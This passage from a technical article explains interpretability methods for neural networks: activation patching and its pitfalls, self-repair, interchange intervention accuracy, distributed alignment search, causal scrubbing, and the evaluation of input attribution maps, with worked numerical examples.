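If heads A and B are redundant, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who corrupts heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring them one at a time shows that both do. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one reveals its role, but restoring either one alone doesn't. The meaning of a score of 0 therefore depends on the direction of the test. According to the guide in *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining these methods to non-experts, an unchanged output in a restoring test means that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That would be wrong when the model needs both heads, because A holds information the model can't do without.

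Patching in both directions catches these two cases, but real circuits mix them. Testing pairs of heads helps but takes many more runs, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. The usual way to confirm a proposed circuit is to corrupt everything outside it at once, over a wide range of prompts, and check that the behaviour survives. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this shows the components are sufficient, but not that they are the smallest sufficient set.

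Restoring can also miss the earlier parts of a circuit, which they illustrate with a made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting any of these parts breaks the behaviour, so corrupting finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Restoring finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A high restoring score at a late component is therefore no evidence that the model computes the answer there.

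### What to write in

A researcher without a matched second prompt can ablate the activation instead. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, usually an unrelated one.

Ablation removes all the information an activation carries, including what language the text is in, so the output suffers if the model needed any of it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to patch in activations from a matched prompt in most situations. Zero ablation is the hardest kind to defend, because zero is an arbitrary value for the network. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it. Mean ablation preserves the constant but may use a value that no actual input produces. Resampling uses a value the model does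 produce, but that value carries content from its source text, so a single sample is weak evidence. McGrath and colleagues resampled from 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variation from one to the next.

### Logit difference or probability

Logit differences reflect a component's contribution more evenly than probabilities do, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits are a linear function of that sum, apart from a final rescaling. Probabilities respond unevenly to changes in logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. Measured in probability, the same contribution from the same head can therefore look large or negligible depending on what other components contribute.

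Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the task with John and Mary, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which put the lower threshold at −0.027. But "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score lower than −0.03. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it when measuring probability, but they found both heads when measuring logit difference.

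The choice of metric can also affect conclusions about how a model works. Meng and colleagues had proposed that models recall facts at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every position. The total effect at that last token was 4.33 times the effect at the name's middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured logit difference.

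Logit difference can make damage look like recovery. In the example with LD values of 3 and −1, suppose a patch removes the model's preference between "Paris" and "Rome", so that LD becomes 0. The score is (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25, although the patch carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to see whether "Paris" rose or "Rome" merely fell. They also warn against using accuracy for exploratory work, because it detects only the component that happens to change the model's answer and misses others that contribute just as much. To measure the effect on the whole output rather than on two tokens, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

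### How much to replace

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single heads, MLP layers or neurons once it is clear where to look. In large models, attribution patching can help narrow the search because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching more quickly.

Patching each layer and position in turn can show information moving through the model. When Bhattacharyya and Wein patched attention outputs in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, swaps at "so" or "yet" affected the answer in the early-to-middle layers, while swaps at the last position, where the model produces its answer, affected it in later middle layers. This is what we would expect if attention heads copy the meaning of the conjunction forward, as they may copy the plural from "keys" to "cabinet".

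Researchers sometimes patch a window of several layers together because patching a single layer has little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared joint patches of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers with the sum of the corresponding single-layer effects. The joint patches gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Because patching layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone, a peak reflects the joint effect of the whole window, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

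Patching a component changes the input of every later component that reads from it. Path patching sends the new value to one chosen receiver, while the others still receive the old one. Suppose head A affects the output and a later head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may write to the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A gives the same result either way. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

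### Self-repair

The redundant heads in the table both work in the normal run. In real models, researchers also find components that do little until another one fails. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, "backup" heads copied the name instead. They suspected that this was due to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors redundancy.

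McGrath and colleagues tested that suspicion on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers react. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. After the ablation of an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, while late MLP layers that normally push the top token down pushed less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributes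 1 logit would appear to contribute about 0.3 in an ablation test. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

Self-repair is less regular for individual heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this on ordinary text in several model families and found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction. For some heads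 with a sizeable direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablating the head. Because self-repair varies this much, a fixed correction factor can't remove the distortion it causes.

Some of it has nothing to do with backups. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets amplified. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

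$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Bigl(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Bigr)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a correct token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and suppose the divisor ratio is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling has hidden more than a third of the effect. In their data this mechanism offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they regard as a rough indication only. It also bears on the choice of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the rescaling favoured repair on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with the mean and every token with zeros.

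Another mechanism is cancellation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This correctly measures the head's net effect on the final answer but understates what the head itself computes, so whether the test has missed a cause depends on which of these is in question. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often do much of this cancelling, although the neurons involved vary between prompts.

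*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cancellation is common even without intervention. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch from opposing that contribution to supplying some of it, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the cancellation, and they did not measure how much of the final answer it preserves. GPT-2 does not show the cancellation pattern, although Wang and colleagues found backup heads in it, so the pattern and backup heads can't be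 the same phenomenon.

Self-repair is often tolerable when a researcher only wants to know which components belong to a circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. The test can miss borderline components and any whose effect is completely offset by self-repair. Comparing direct with total effects helps identify these. Holding the final normalization divisor at its original value removes the rescaling, and path patching prevents other components from reacting.

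### A multiple-choice test from 2026

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, asked when a language model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. The model has to pick the right option and produce its letter, and it could do both together or one after the other. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on two sets of questions. The first had 100 artificial prompts which state, for example, that an object is white, ask for its colour, and offer (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. The second had 2,365 school science questions. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be a letter.

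They first examined the activations without changing them. At the line break after the last option, a probe could identify which option the model would pick, well before the model answered. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. The probe at the line break could still identify the picked option's position in the list but not its new letter, which became readable only late in the network and near the end of the prompt. This suggests that the model picks an option first and looks up its letter later. But a probe can read information that the model never uses, so they turned to patching.

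They created corrupted prompts by giving the correct option's letter to another option, or by exchanging the contents of the two options. They then restored activations at the line breaks after both options, in two ways. One replaced the whole residual vector. The other changed only one direction $w$, which a probe had learned as a marker of whether an option is correct:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}})\,w$$

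Here $r$ is the residual vector and $s$ is its coordinate along $w$. Each clean activation could go to the option with the same content or to the option with the same letter. The scores, normalised as above, were:

| Model and change | Direction only, same content | Direction only, same letter | Whole vector, same content | Whole vector, same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, letters exchanged | −0.01 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
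| Llama, contents exchanged | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, letters exchanged | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, contents exchanged | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The scores of 0.87 and 0.75 are the strongest evidence here. Marking A as correct and B as incorrect, along a single direction at two positions, recovered most of the clean answer's logit in Llama but less than half in Qwen. Wong and colleagues conclude that this marker transfers better by letter than by content, but the comparison is uneven because "White" is the correct option in both prompts. When the patch goes to the same content, there is hardly any difference in correctness to copy, so a score near zero is expected. The row with 0.75 and 0.18 also shows that patching a larger unit doesn't always have a larger effect. The whole vector contains the useful direction but also brings in the content of a different option,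 which conflicts with the surrounding text.

The score uses only the logit of the clean answer rather than a logit difference, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters equally would count as recovery.

In a last experiment, Wong and colleagues restored the directions that a second probe used to identify the winning option. The score was close to zero at the line break after the last option, where that probe had read the winner accurately. It rose sharply only at the final bracket, immediately before the letter. They infer that the information at the line break doesn't control the answer by itself. That is a reasonable inference from a restoring test, but it leaves open whether the model uses the information at all. The line breaks after the individual options still held their corrupted values. If the model combines those values with the later summary, restoring the summary alone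 would have no effect, just as restoring one head has no effect when the model needs two together. Copying a corrupted winner into the clean run at the same line break would test that possibility, but they report no such run.

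## Testing a proposed algorithm with interchange interventions

An activation patching score measures how far a swap moves the output, but a proposed algorithm also determines which output each swap should produce. Wong and colleagues' account of multiple-choice answering, in which the model picks an option and then looks up its letter, is close to an algorithm. However, their scores measured how much of the clean answer's logit each patch restored, not whether the patched run produced the letter that the account predicts.

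In 2021, Geiger and colleagues set out a procedure for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model and aligns its variables with locations in the network. They then replace a variable's value with the value it takes on a different input, make the same swap at the aligned location in the network, and check whether the two outputs match.

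### Causal models, alignments and abstraction

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and equations that compute each variable's value from other variables. The algorithm for adding three digits has inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, an intermediate variable $V=x+y$, and the output $V+z$. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and the arithmetic of its layers as its equations. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the input $(1,2,3)$, setting $V$ to 9 makes the output 12, because the last equation still adds $z=3$.

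An alignment links the two models. It assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of network locations, with no location in two sets, and a function that translates the activations there into the variable's value. Locations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm can stay unassigned. Write $\tau$ for all the translations together, $N$ for the network and $A$ for the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I\leftarrow i$ that $\tau$ can translate,

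$$\tau\bigl(N_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\bigr)=A_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

On the left side, we change the activations, run the network and translate the result. On the right side, we first translate the change, then apply it to the algorithm. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, both sides give the same result.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the general theory, divides this relation into three simplifications: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The algorithm can therefore be much sparser than the network. In a fully connected network, the location that stores $x+y$ also receives $z$, but the abstraction can still hold if copying the activation into another run transfers no information about $z$.

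The difficulty is that nobody knows $\tau$ for a hidden layer, so nobody can write down the activation that means "9". An interchange intervention gets round this by letting a source input supply both values. Let $A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the algorithm's output on the base input $b$ when $V$ takes the value it has on the source input $s$, and let $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output after the same swap at location $L$. The test is whether

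$$A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa\bigl(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr)$$

for all pairs of inputs, where $\kappa$ turns the network's raw output into the kind of answer the algorithm gives, usually by taking the top-scoring label. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs that pass. With $n$ inputs there are $n^2$ ordered pairs, so

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\bigl[A_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa(N_{L\leftarrow s}(b))\bigr]$$

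where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

For an algorithm with one intermediate variable, passing the test on every pair of inputs establishes that the algorithm is an abstraction of the model. Algorithms with several variables require further tests, including swaps of more than one variable at a time. The test also compares only outputs. If the addition algorithm had an extra variable $x-y$ that did not affect its output, a researcher could align that variable with a neuron that has no effect on the model's output, and the alignment would pass every swap.

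### Choosing pairs that can fail

Geiger and colleagues' illustration, with base $(1,2,3)$ and source $(4,5,6)$, can't distinguish $(x+y)+z$ from $x+(y+z)$, because swapping in the source's intermediate sum gives 12 for both. If the source is $(x',y',z')$, the first order gives $x'+y'+z$ after the swap and the second gives $x+y'+z'$, which are equal whenever $x'-x=z'-z$. For digits drawn at random from 0 to 9, that happens in 6.7% of pairs. A network that adds in the order that wasn't proposed would therefore have an IIA of only 6.7% on random pairs, and the test would expose the mismatch. But if a researcher made every source by adding the same number to all three digits of the base, the condition would hold for every pair, and the wrong algorithm would score 100%.

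Before running the experiment, it helps to work out what each competing algorithm predicts for each pair of inputs and to include many pairs on which the predictions differ. This is harder when the output has only two or three possible values, because the predictions then match by chance more often.

### Right on every input, wrong inside

A perfect score requires the network to behave like the algorithm. The pairs include each input paired with itself, and copying an activation into the run it came from changes nothing. On those pairs the test simply asks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. If every swap passes, their outputs match on every input. (A high but imperfect score carries no such guarantee. With 1,000 inputs, the self-swaps make up only 0.1% of the pairs.)

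The reverse doesn't hold. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a very small network. It takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to answer true only if both are true. It has two hidden units and answers true if their sum is greater than 1.

| Input $(p,q)$ | $H_1=0.45p+0.05q$ | $H_2=0.05p+0.50q$ | Sum | Answer |
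|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| (1,0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| (0,1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The model answers all four inputs correctly. The hypothesis is that $H_1$ stores $p$, $H_2$ stores $q$, and the output combines them. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows a swap at either of the two units, so the test consists of 32 swaps.

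Take the swaps at $H_1$. The algorithm answers true if $p$ is true in the source and $q$ is true in the base, which is the case for four pairs. The sums in the network are:

| | Base (1,1), $H_2=0.55$ | Base (0,1), $H_2=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source (1,1), $H_1=0.50$ | 1.05, true | 1.00, false |
| Source (1,0), $H_1=0.45$ | 1.00, false | 0.95, false |

Three of the four are wrong. The other 12 swaps at $H_1$ correctly give false. The swaps at $H_2$ also produce three failures, so 6 of 32 swaps fail and the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

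That figure overstates the support for the hypothesis, because a network that always answered false would pass 24 of the 32 swaps, or 75%. In each unit, the only swap that correctly gives true copies $(1,1)$ into itself. Of the eight swaps that should change the answer, four succeed, all of them from true to false.

The failures occur because each unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the network gets over the threshold on $(1,1)$ only when both of these small contributions are present. They count against the hypothesis even though no input produces $H_1=0.45$ together with $H_2=0.50$ and the network makes no mistakes on real inputs. Under the hypothesis, 0.45 and 0.50 both mean "$p$ is true", so replacing one with the other should not change the output. In these cases it does, so merging the two values misdescribes the network.

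The example was meant to introduce interchange intervention training, which adjusts a network's weights until the results of its swaps match the algorithm's. A single update raised the weight of $p$ in $H_1$ from 0.45 to 0.5012 and changed other weights by similarly small amounts. All 32 swaps then matched the algorithm, and the network's answers to the four inputs stayed the same.

### A language model that compares sentences

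The main experiment in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 work used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), fills a template with quantifiers, negations, adjectives and adverbs. In one example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT, fine-tuned on these sentences, reached 88.5% on a difficult test set. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, reached 46.3% after being trained from scratch.

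The natural hypothesis was that BERT did well because it had learned something like the algorithm that generated the labels. That algorithm works up a tree, computing the relation between corresponding words, then between the phrases containing them, and finally between the sentences. For example, suppose the base pair has the premise "every baker eats some bread" and the hypothesis "every angry baker eats some bread". The premise has the broader subject, and the answer is entailment. In the source pair, the premise has the narrower subject, such as "some angry baker" followed by "some baker". If the source's relation replaces the one in the base pair, the algorithm treats the base pair as an inference from every angry baker to every baker, and the answer becomes neutral. If BERT computes the relation between the subjects at some location, copying the activation there from the source pair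 to the base pair should also change BERT's answer from entailment to neutral.

They tested one intermediate variable of the tree at a time, substituting the definitions of the others into the equations. Trying every location in BERT would have taken too long, so for each variable they considered only the vectors above the relevant words and above the special tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence. This still required 154 sets of experiments, one for each of 14 variables at each of 11 layers, and each set took an average of 1.15 hours. Each set used 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, which gave a million ordered pairs.

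Many of those pairs are weak tests, because the algorithm gives the same label before and after the swap. When they mapped success rates over layers and positions, they counted only swaps that should change the label. To measure how much of the data the algorithm explained exactly, they linked two examples if the swaps between them matched in both directions, then searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other (a clique, in graph theory). Within such a group, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. They required the group to contain at least one link with a label-changing swap.

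Interchange interventions revealed a sizeable clique at some location in BERT for almost all the variables. The BiLSTM's cliques were much smaller. For the relation between the object noun phrases, the best location in BERT was the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective. On the examples in that clique, BERT had combined the two nouns and their adjectives by that layer and used the result in its answer.

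This is good evidence that BERT computes some of the algorithm's intermediate relations on part of the data, as the researchers claim. The clique measure is strict in that a single failed swap excludes an example. But it is lenient in that the researchers find the clique after seeing which swaps succeeded, and they require only one link that changes the label, so a large clique could consist mostly of swaps that should have no effect. Testing the variables separately also doesn't show whether BERT computes the whole tree on any one example.

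BERT's training data included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, and its test accuracy fell to 54.5% without the phrase pairs. The phrase labels supplied the relations between phrases but did not specify where BERT should store them or whether it should use them on full sentences. The BiLSTM was trained with the same phrase labels and developed far less of the structure.

### What probes found in the same network

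Geiger and colleagues also trained probes on 12,800 examples to read the same relations from BERT's activations. For the object noun phrases, the probes detected the relation at nearly every location tested, but the swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on randomly assigned labels, to correct for what a probe can learn by itself, made no qualitative difference.

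The extreme case is the three-unit network described earlier, in which a probe reads $x+y$ perfectly from a unit that is disconnected from the output. A swap at that unit passes only if both inputs have the same $x+y$. For random digits, that is again 6.7% of input pairs, so the probe's accuracy is 100% but the IIA is 6.7%.

### Learning the alignment

The search in BERT assumed that each variable has its own separate set of activations. It need not. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give another network that computes "both true", in which the hidden layer is the input $(p,q)$ rotated by 20 degrees:

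$$H_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad H_2=0.34p+0.94q$$

The network answers true if $H_1+H_2$ exceeds 1.8. $H_1$ and $H_2$ are 0.60 and 1.28 on $(1,1)$, so the answer is true. They are −0.34 and 0.94 on $(0,1)$, so the answer is false. If $H_1$ stores $p$, copying its value from $(1,1)$ into the run on $(0,1)$ should change the answer to true. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer stays false. Repeating the 32 swaps by hand gives two failures, an IIA of 93.75%.

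Yet the network does keep $p$ and $q$ separate, though not in individual units. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are exactly $p$ and $q$. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the units hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs true. All 32 swaps now pass, so the first test's result depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activation vectors on the base and the source, $R$ a rotation, and $M$ a list with a 1 for each rotated coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep. The new activation is

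$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{-1}\bigl[(1-M)\odot Rh_b+M\odot Rh_s\bigr]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the network's output after the swap agrees with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They hypothesized that the network computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 on the swaps used to train the rotation. The best alignment found by searching over groups of whole neurons had an IIA of 0.60.

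Their other result shows that a perfect IIA does not establish that a model has already computed the proposed relation at the tested location. They fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the premise and "car" in the hypothesis. An algorithm with two variables, whether the first word entails the second and whether the sentence contains a negation, reached an IIA of 1.00 in layer 9. A location that merely holds both words would pass the same swaps, because copying both words also copies their relation, and later layers could do the comparing. So they searched inside the entailment subspace for a smaller part that carries only the identity of one word, and found one with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They describe the apparent entailment relation as a "data structure" holding two words. The same check on the equality network stayed at chance, about 0.5, which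 supports the view that the network had computed an equality and discarded the objects.

### Four algorithms for one language model

With DAS, researchers still have to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made that number learnable too and applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a lower and an upper limit, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, followed by a price. Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the price lay between the limits and "no" otherwise, and it was correct 85% of the time. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, then searched seven layers for each algorithm's intermediate values.

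| Algorithm | Intermediate value | Highest IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

They conclude that Alpaca checks the price against the limits of the range, rather than measuring its distance from the middle or passing the range along as a single value. The first two algorithms are compatible because the second only adds a variable to the first.

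A learned rotation for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, so it could conceivably reproduce the training swaps without matching anything in the model. Wu and colleagues therefore checked whether the alignments carried over to new prompts. A rotation learned with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.94 on those limits and 0.95 on limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.83 when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, and also 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These transfers are better evidence than the original scores, because a variable such as "above the lower limit" ought to mean the same thing whatever the limit is.

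Wu and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't prove the structure is absent, since the model might store a value in a way that no rotation can isolate. Success for one algorithm also doesn't rule out others that nobody has proposed.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a different way to test a hypothesis about a network. The method swaps activations that the hypothesis implies are interchangeable, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Redwood Research used it on a small language model that continues repeated text and on a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

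For the addition algorithm, the hypothesis implies that the activation for $x+y$ on $(1,2,3)$ can be replaced with the one from $(0,3,8)$, because both sums are 3. Causal scrubbing copies the second activation into the first run, and the output should stay at 6. A network that adds $y+z$ first fails this test, since its hidden sum on $(0,3,8)$ is 11 and the output becomes 12. An interchange intervention would also use sources with a different sum, and would compare the network's new output with the algorithm's. Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to decide which replacements should leave the output unchanged, so it never needs to compute the algorithm's output.

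The method also replaces the values of whatever the hypothesis leaves out. In the network where the unit for $x+y$ is disconnected, replacing that unit's value doesn't change the output, so the hypothesis passes this part of the test. But the hypothesis that the output comes from that unit and the one for $z$ implies that the third unit, which holds $x+y+z$, is irrelevant. Replacing the third unit's value with one from a random input changes the output, so the hypothesis fails.

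Because the swaps are restricted in this way, a hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it always passes while explaining nothing. In other ways causal scrubbing is stricter than an ordinary swap, because it treats each path through the network separately. One component's output can be replaced with different values for different receiving components, which creates combinations that an ordinary swap can't. This can make the number of computations grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing, activation patching and DAS within one theory of causal abstraction, which makes it easier to see that they differ mainly in which interventions they run and what they compare afterwards.

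### What a score of 70% means

Geiger and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the higher the IIA, the more justified a researcher is in reasoning about the algorithm instead of the network. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) are more cautious in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They ask whether an algorithm is mostly right if 70% of swaps succeed, or whether it could still be a completely misleading description.

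Comparing each score with a baseline and a ceiling removes some of the uncertainty. In the Alpaca experiment, a random rotation gives the mid-point algorithm about 0.60, and the model's own accuracy of 0.85 is a rough ceiling. The mid-point algorithm's score of 0.70 therefore covers (0.70 − 0.60)/(0.85 − 0.60) = 40% of that range. The algorithm with both boundaries has a baseline of 0.50 and scores 0.86, which covers (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.85 − 0.50), or just over 100%, because a swap occasionally corrects one of the model's errors. The gap between the good and bad hypotheses is wider than the raw scores suggest, though the mid-point algorithm still scores above its baseline.

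Scaling doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose a network follows the algorithm on 84% of inputs and does something else on the rest, and a swap succeeds only when both the base and the source come from that 84%. The IIA is then 0.84², or about 0.70, even though the algorithm is exactly right for most inputs. But the same score could come from failures scattered over all the inputs, and then there may be no substantial group of inputs on which the algorithm can be trusted.

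Pîslar and colleagues found something like a mixture in GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They used DAS to look for each number and each partial sum in every layer. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, $x+y$ fitted better than $y+z$ or $x+z$, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at $y$ can't use $z$. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly. An algorithm whose only intermediate value is the total had an IIA of 1.00 in every layer, but it is worthless as an explanation because it doesn't specify the order of the steps.

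A weak hypothesis can thus easily reach a high IIA, so they also report the hypothesis's strength. A hypothesis may assign different inputs to different algorithms, and its strength is the share of inputs it assigns to an algorithm other than the trivial one. The researcher sets a minimum IIA and looks for the strongest hypothesis that reaches it. This relaxes the 2021 clique search, which they considered too rigid because a single failed swap disqualified a whole set of inputs.

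On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, they could explain at most half of the 64 possible inputs with a single algorithm when they required an IIA of 1.00. One combination of two algorithms covered 75%, and another covered 88%. When they required an IIA of only 0.8, single algorithms covered all the inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

We should discount these gains somewhat, because the procedure groups inputs by which swaps succeeded, and this partly guarantees that the combination will score well on those swaps. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate such a combination with a network that adds $x$ and $y$ first if $x$ is at most 3, and $y$ and $z$ first if $x$ is between 4 and 6. A rule like this would be a much stronger finding than a list of inputs, because someone could state it before running the swaps, and the results could contradict it.

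## Input attributions judged by internal evidence

A heat-map specifies no algorithm, so a swap made in the model has no matching swap in the explanation. But a high insertion score is evidence of the model's reasoning only if the top-ranked pixels restore the prediction through the same internal features that originally produced it. Zhang and McMillan tested this on image classifiers and found maps whose excellent insertion scores mostly persisted after those features were removed, a phenomenon they call pathway rerouting.

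### Optimising the insertion curve

Most attribution methods compute scores by some rule, and researchers then evaluate the scores with the insertion test. Zhang and McMillan wanted to know what kind of attribution map does best on the test when nothing else constrains it, so they wrote Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), a method that searches for the best possible insertion curve.

EQO learns a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel of the original image $x$, 0 replaces it with the pixel of a plain reference image $R$, and values in between blend the two. To keep a fraction $k$ of the $P$ pixels, EQO minimises

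$$-f\bigl(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot R\bigr)+\beta\,\Bigl|\sum_p m_p-kP\Bigr|$$

where $f$ is the logit of the class that the network predicted for the untouched image. The first term pushes that logit up, and the second penalises a mask that keeps too much or too little. The network's weights stay fixed. EQO solves this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels, starting with the smallest mask and making each larger mask contain the one before. The average of the five masks is the heat-map, and the standard insertion test then uses only its ranking of the pixels.

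On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO's maps averaged an insertion score of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet-50, two convolutional classifiers. The best existing method in the comparison scored 0.487 and 0.566.

### The ratio ρ

A convolutional network's activations come in channels, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. To find the channels that supported the original prediction, Zhang and McMillan ran the network on the intact photograph and zeroed channels one by one. They did this in the last block before the classification layers, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. At each step they tried every remaining channel and zeroed the one whose removal lowered the predicted class's probability most. They stopped when the probability fell to half its original value. The resulting set $S$ depends only on the photograph and the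 network, and they used the same set for every heat-map.

They then repeated the insertion test with the channels in $S$ zeroed at every step and computed

$$\rho=\frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

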